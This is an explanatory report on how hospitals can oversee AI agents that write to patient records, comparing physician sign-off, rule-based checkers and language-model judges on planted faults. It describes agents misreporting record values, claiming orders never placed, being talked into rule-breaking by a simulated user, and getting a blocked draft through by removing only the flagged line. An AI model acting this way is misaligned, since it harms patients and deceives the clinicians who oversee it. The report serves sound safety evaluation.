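The careful physician removes about four-fifths of the errors and the hurried one removes hardly any, but both leave the same signature in the audit trail. A hospital can tell them apart only by measuring the review itself, such as how long each draft was open and how often the physician changed it. Review times can mislead, because an expert may rightly approve a routine renewal in three seconds. A fairer test would give physicians some deliberately wrong drafts for fictitious patients during training and count how many they approve.

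A slow and careful review can fail too if the agent supplies the facts. Suppose an agent reads a letter with a false weight, drafts a dose to match, and writes the summary that the physician consults before signing. The draft and the summary will agree because they share a source. The physician would do better to check the weight in the original record or on the scale, but looking everything up again would cancel much of the time the agent saves. Software that automatically reviews the agent's drafts could reduce this work, provided it doesn't rely on the same summary.

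Signatures are still worth requiring for any order that can hurt a patient, because without them nobody is expected to check the order. They work best when they are few. A hospital could let an agent file low-risk, reversible changes without approval, which would give physicians more time to review orders for dangerous drugs. For those orders, the physician could enter a dose before seeing the agent's draft, and the EHR could show the draft only if the two doses differed. That would restore the independence that makes a second check useful, though the physician would have to do the calculation that the agent was meant to take over.

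## How well do automated checkers catch harmful actions by an AI agent?

Clinicians won't catch every wrong draft before they sign it, so hospitals may want software to do part of the reviewing. A rule-based checker applies fixed rules written in code, such as requiring an agent to look up a laboratory result before it orders a certain drug. A judge is a second language model that reads what the agent did and decides whether it was correct and safe. In November 2026 Ghafouri tested both kinds of checker by planting known faults in agents' work, so there was little doubt about which runs were wrong.

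### Planting one fault at a time

Ghafouri built the test on *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated tasks also used to show that an agent's orders can vary from run to run. Two physicians wrote the tasks, which fall into ten categories, such as finding a test result, recording a blood pressure or ordering a medicine. The tasks draw on 785,207 entries from the records of 100 real patients, with names and other identifying details removed. The agent has nine FHIR functions and up to eight rounds, and in each round it can read from the record, send a change or finish. In one task, it looks up a patient's latest potassium result and, if the result is too low, orders a replacement dose calculated from the shortfall. A grading program compares the agent's answers with reference answers and checks its orders against a set of rules.

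Ghafouri had two agents attempt these tasks and 15 additional medication tasks, totaling 1,260 runs. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the grading program and a stricter rule-based checker, which also examined the steps the agent took. Where no suitable run existed, Ghafouri scripted one from the reference solution. This produced 193 correct runs, 137 by agents and 56 scripted.

Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs and put a single fault in each. In the potassium task, for example, a faulty copy might leave out the lookup, so the agent orders the right dose without seeing the result. Another 60 copies contained only harmless edits, such as fields in a different order, to test whether judges would object to any change. These edits made little difference to the judges' verdicts.

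The six judges were open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. They judged each run separately, whether correct or faulty, without a correct version to compare it against, as they would have to in a hospital.

### Why a high detection rate can mean nothing

Ghafouri scored the judges by paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct twins that it flags. If *a* is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, *b* the number in which it flags only the correct one, and *n* the number of pairs, then

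discrimination = (*a* − *b*) / *n*.

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0. Here are two invented judges, each of which has read 100 pairs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags both runs | 45 | 4 |
| Flags only the faulty run | 15 | 46 |
| Flags only the correct run | 15 | 1 |
| Flags neither | 25 | 49 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.45 |

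Judge A detects more faults than Judge B, which misses half of them. But Judge A also flags 60% of the correct runs, so only a warning from Judge B is useful evidence of a fault.

The measure comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a similar test with a simulated customer-service agent. One small model flagged 397 of 400 runs, so its detection rate was 99%, but it did not discriminate between faulty and correct runs. A larger model was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It could not detect four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of runs with those faults and flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

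Agreement with human experts can also make a model judge look more reliable than it is. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *PatientAgentBench* that a panel of model judges came within one point of clinicians' ratings 79% to 93% of the time on a five-point scale. A judge that gave almost every conversation a 4 might do well on that measure while missing the few dangerous ones.

### What the judge has to see

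Ghafouri varied how much of each run the judges saw. These are the averages for all six judges when the instructions told them to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the fault | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests to the record | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
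| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer did no better than chance at telling faulty runs from correct ones. Changing the instructions to ask for an overall verdict did not help, and the judges then flagged 56% of the correct runs. They did no better when the fault had changed the answer, because a wrong laboratory value looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that can't look it up.

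Showing the judges the record's responses made the biggest difference to false alarms, which fell from 39% to 7%. A judge that sees an order without the test result behind it cannot determine whether the order was justified, and these judges often classified such orders as unjustified.

Showing judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination by 0.18 for runs in which the agent misreported a value from the record. Perhaps the reasoning made the false value seem better supported. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a judge had passed a run as safe, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record but did not treat this as a fault.

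In Ghafouri's study, a checker's instructions mattered less than the evidence it was given, but instructions can also make a difference. Mohammadi showed one model every step of the agent's work and asked it to judge only the final reply. The model's discrimination was 0.69 on faults that left the reply unchanged. When Mohammadi told the model to check each step, it caught all of these faults without flagging any of their correct counterparts.

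### Rules and judges miss different faults

The grading program that comes with MedAgentBench caught 91% of the planted faults, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. It examines the answer and the order, and both were right. It also has reference answers, which no hospital has for its own patients. The other two methods did not use them:

| Planted fault | Faulty runs | Caught by the rule-based checker | Caught by a majority of the judges |
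|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order claimed but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

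The checker missed every wrong code because none of the rules Ghafouri lists covers codes. The judges had no such list and recognised that the agent had ordered the wrong thing. The checker caught every skipped or ignored laboratory result, but the judges missed some. A hospital that investigated every run flagged by either the checker or a majority of the judges would catch 97% of the planted faults.

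One method or the other caught everything in every category except misreported values, so the remaining 3% must all be misreported values, about 12 of the 60, or one in five. This category matters particularly to a hospital worried about tampering, because the next clinician may read the agent's account and never open the original result.

Ghafouri gives no false-alarm rate for the combination. The checker could not raise false alarms on the correct runs, because Ghafouri had chosen only runs that passed it, so any false alarms came from the judges. The six judges individually flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs, and their rates add up to 39%. If a majority means at least four of the six, each false alarm from the combination requires at least four individual ones, so the combination flagged at most about 10% of the correct runs. The rate could be higher in a hospital, where some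 correct runs would break the checker's rules.

The false alarms were unevenly spread. On average, the judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check, but their discrimination on those runs was at most 0.74. They must therefore have also flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs, in which the agent had done the check. If one run in a hundred were faulty, only 25% of even the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

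Combining all six judges raised discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best one alone, because they mostly missed the same faults. Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, scored 0.73, while the general model of the same size and family scored 0.81. MedGemma also judged four of the nine tenfold overdoses safe, while every other judge caught all nine. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a German university hospital in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. With one set of instructions, MedGemma found only 13% of the potentially harmful errors that experts had marked in letters to patients. Hospitals should test a judge on their own tasks before relying on it, even if it was adapted for medicine.

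In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) used language models to help write a safety policy for MedAgentBench and found that code could enforce 34 of the policy's 57 applicable requirements. Most of the 34 needed only a simple check of the agent's request. The researchers left out rules for ten of the 34, including the right dose units for each drug, because they lacked the medical knowledge to write them. Code could not enforce requirements such as "no invented information", which need a judge.

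Hong and colleagues then gave an agent the whole policy as written instructions. It broke at least one of the enforceable rules in 23% of ordinary tasks, and in 62% of tasks where a simulated user tried to talk it into breaking one. When code blocked requests that violated those rules, the agent could no longer break them, and it completed 67% of the ordinary tasks instead of 59%. The error messages may have helped, because they told the agent what to correct.

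### Planted faults and real ones

Ghafouri's results provide little evidence about small changes to a dose, because the study included only 18 dose faults and all were tenfold. A smart pump's hard limits would also stop many errors of that size. Of the 34 correct runs that contained a medication order, 32 were scripted, so the study barely tests how judges assess an agent's own medication orders.

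A program inserted the faults using fixed recipes, one per run. Nobody chose them to get past a checker, as a tamperer might, so the 97% figure is not an estimate of how much tampering such a system would catch.

The harm levels are also uncertain, because Ghafouri assigned them by rule and no clinician reviewed them. Only 12 faults were at the highest level, and nine of those were overdoses, which are among the easier faults to recognise.

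Jiang and colleagues designed MedAgentBench not to save the agent's changes, because saving them would mean restarting its record server for each task, which takes about 90 seconds. The judges therefore reviewed proposed orders. A hospital could also compare the chart before and after the agent's work, which might reveal a change the agent never mentioned.

Mistakes that agents make on their own may be harder to catch than planted ones. In Mohammadi's test, a judge told to check each step caught 44 of 50 planted cases (88%) in which the customer-service agent stopped too early. When a real agent made 13 such mistakes, the same judge caught six (46%). The gap is large, though the numbers are small and the same model served as both agent and judge.

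Ghafouri also ran the checker on the agents' original work. It flagged nine of the 587 runs that the grading program had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent had correctly placed no order, but without looking up the result that would have shown none was needed. Skipping that check would not have harmed these patients, but it would be dangerous with a patient who needed the drug.

### Missing information in clinical notes

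LLM judges have more trouble detecting omissions from clinical notes than added or altered content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges a consultation transcript and a note based on it. Some notes lacked an important fact, such as an allergy, and others contained something added or altered. The researchers measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the correct version, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of a judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

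For yes-or-no verdicts, doubling such a score and subtracting 1 gives Ghafouri's measure of paired discrimination. On that scale, the judges scored roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for added or altered content and 0 to 0.3 for omissions. A judge that Fox and colleagues use in their own production system did no better than the others, scoring 0.518 before this conversion.

Omissions are harder for the judge to catch than added falsehoods because the note contains no sentence to check against the transcript. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. This found 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Putting the same procedure in a single long prompt raised those rates to 36.9% and 6.2%, so most notes with omissions still went undetected. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages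 to patients, physicians also missed most omissions, but they caught them about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

This may explain why Ghafouri's judges did comparatively well with skipped laboratory checks. The task specified which result the agent should look up, so the judge could check for that step. A hospital can give a judge the same advantage by writing down the steps each type of order requires, but nobody can list in advance every fact that a particular patient's note should contain.

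Pakull and colleagues conclude that current open-weight judges can help select texts for human review but should not work unsupervised. The judge that found the most errors in the patient letters missed 10% of the major and critical ones and raised many false alarms.

### Checking before the agent writes

A checker is most useful if it acts before a change reaches the chart. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six recent agents that wrote reports on findings and follow-up into simulated records. The agents made their own mistakes, and in about half of the cases one outside document was misleading. For example, a transfer letter listed a collapsed lung on the left when the department's own report listed it on the right.

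Without a checker, 19.4% of the agents' attempts put at least one serious error into the record. Fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rules plus a judge reduced it to 13.2%, about a third lower than without a checker. That reduction is far smaller than a hospital might expect from the 97% detection rate for planted faults.

This judge could read every document available to the agent, but some of that evidence was wrong. In the misleading cases, agents cited the misleading document as the source for 58% of the serious errors they wrote into records. A check only for whether a statement has a source will miss these errors. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source, which applies reconciliation to the agent's reading. When the researchers replaced the judge with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two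 of the agents, it blocked about half as many actions but did not reduce the errors further.

With both safeguards on, 68% of the blocked actions would have been correct, or about three unnecessary blocks for every four attempts. The agents still completed as many tasks as before because they could revise a blocked action and try again. If pharmacists or physicians had to review each block instead, they would soon learn to click through the alerts without checking them.

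When the agent could try again after a block, a serious error still reached the record in 41 of the 170 attempts where a checker had rightly blocked something. Sometimes the agent removed only the statement that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content. A hospital could allow one automatic revision and, if the checker blocks the draft again, send it to a person along with the rejected versions and the documents the agent had read.
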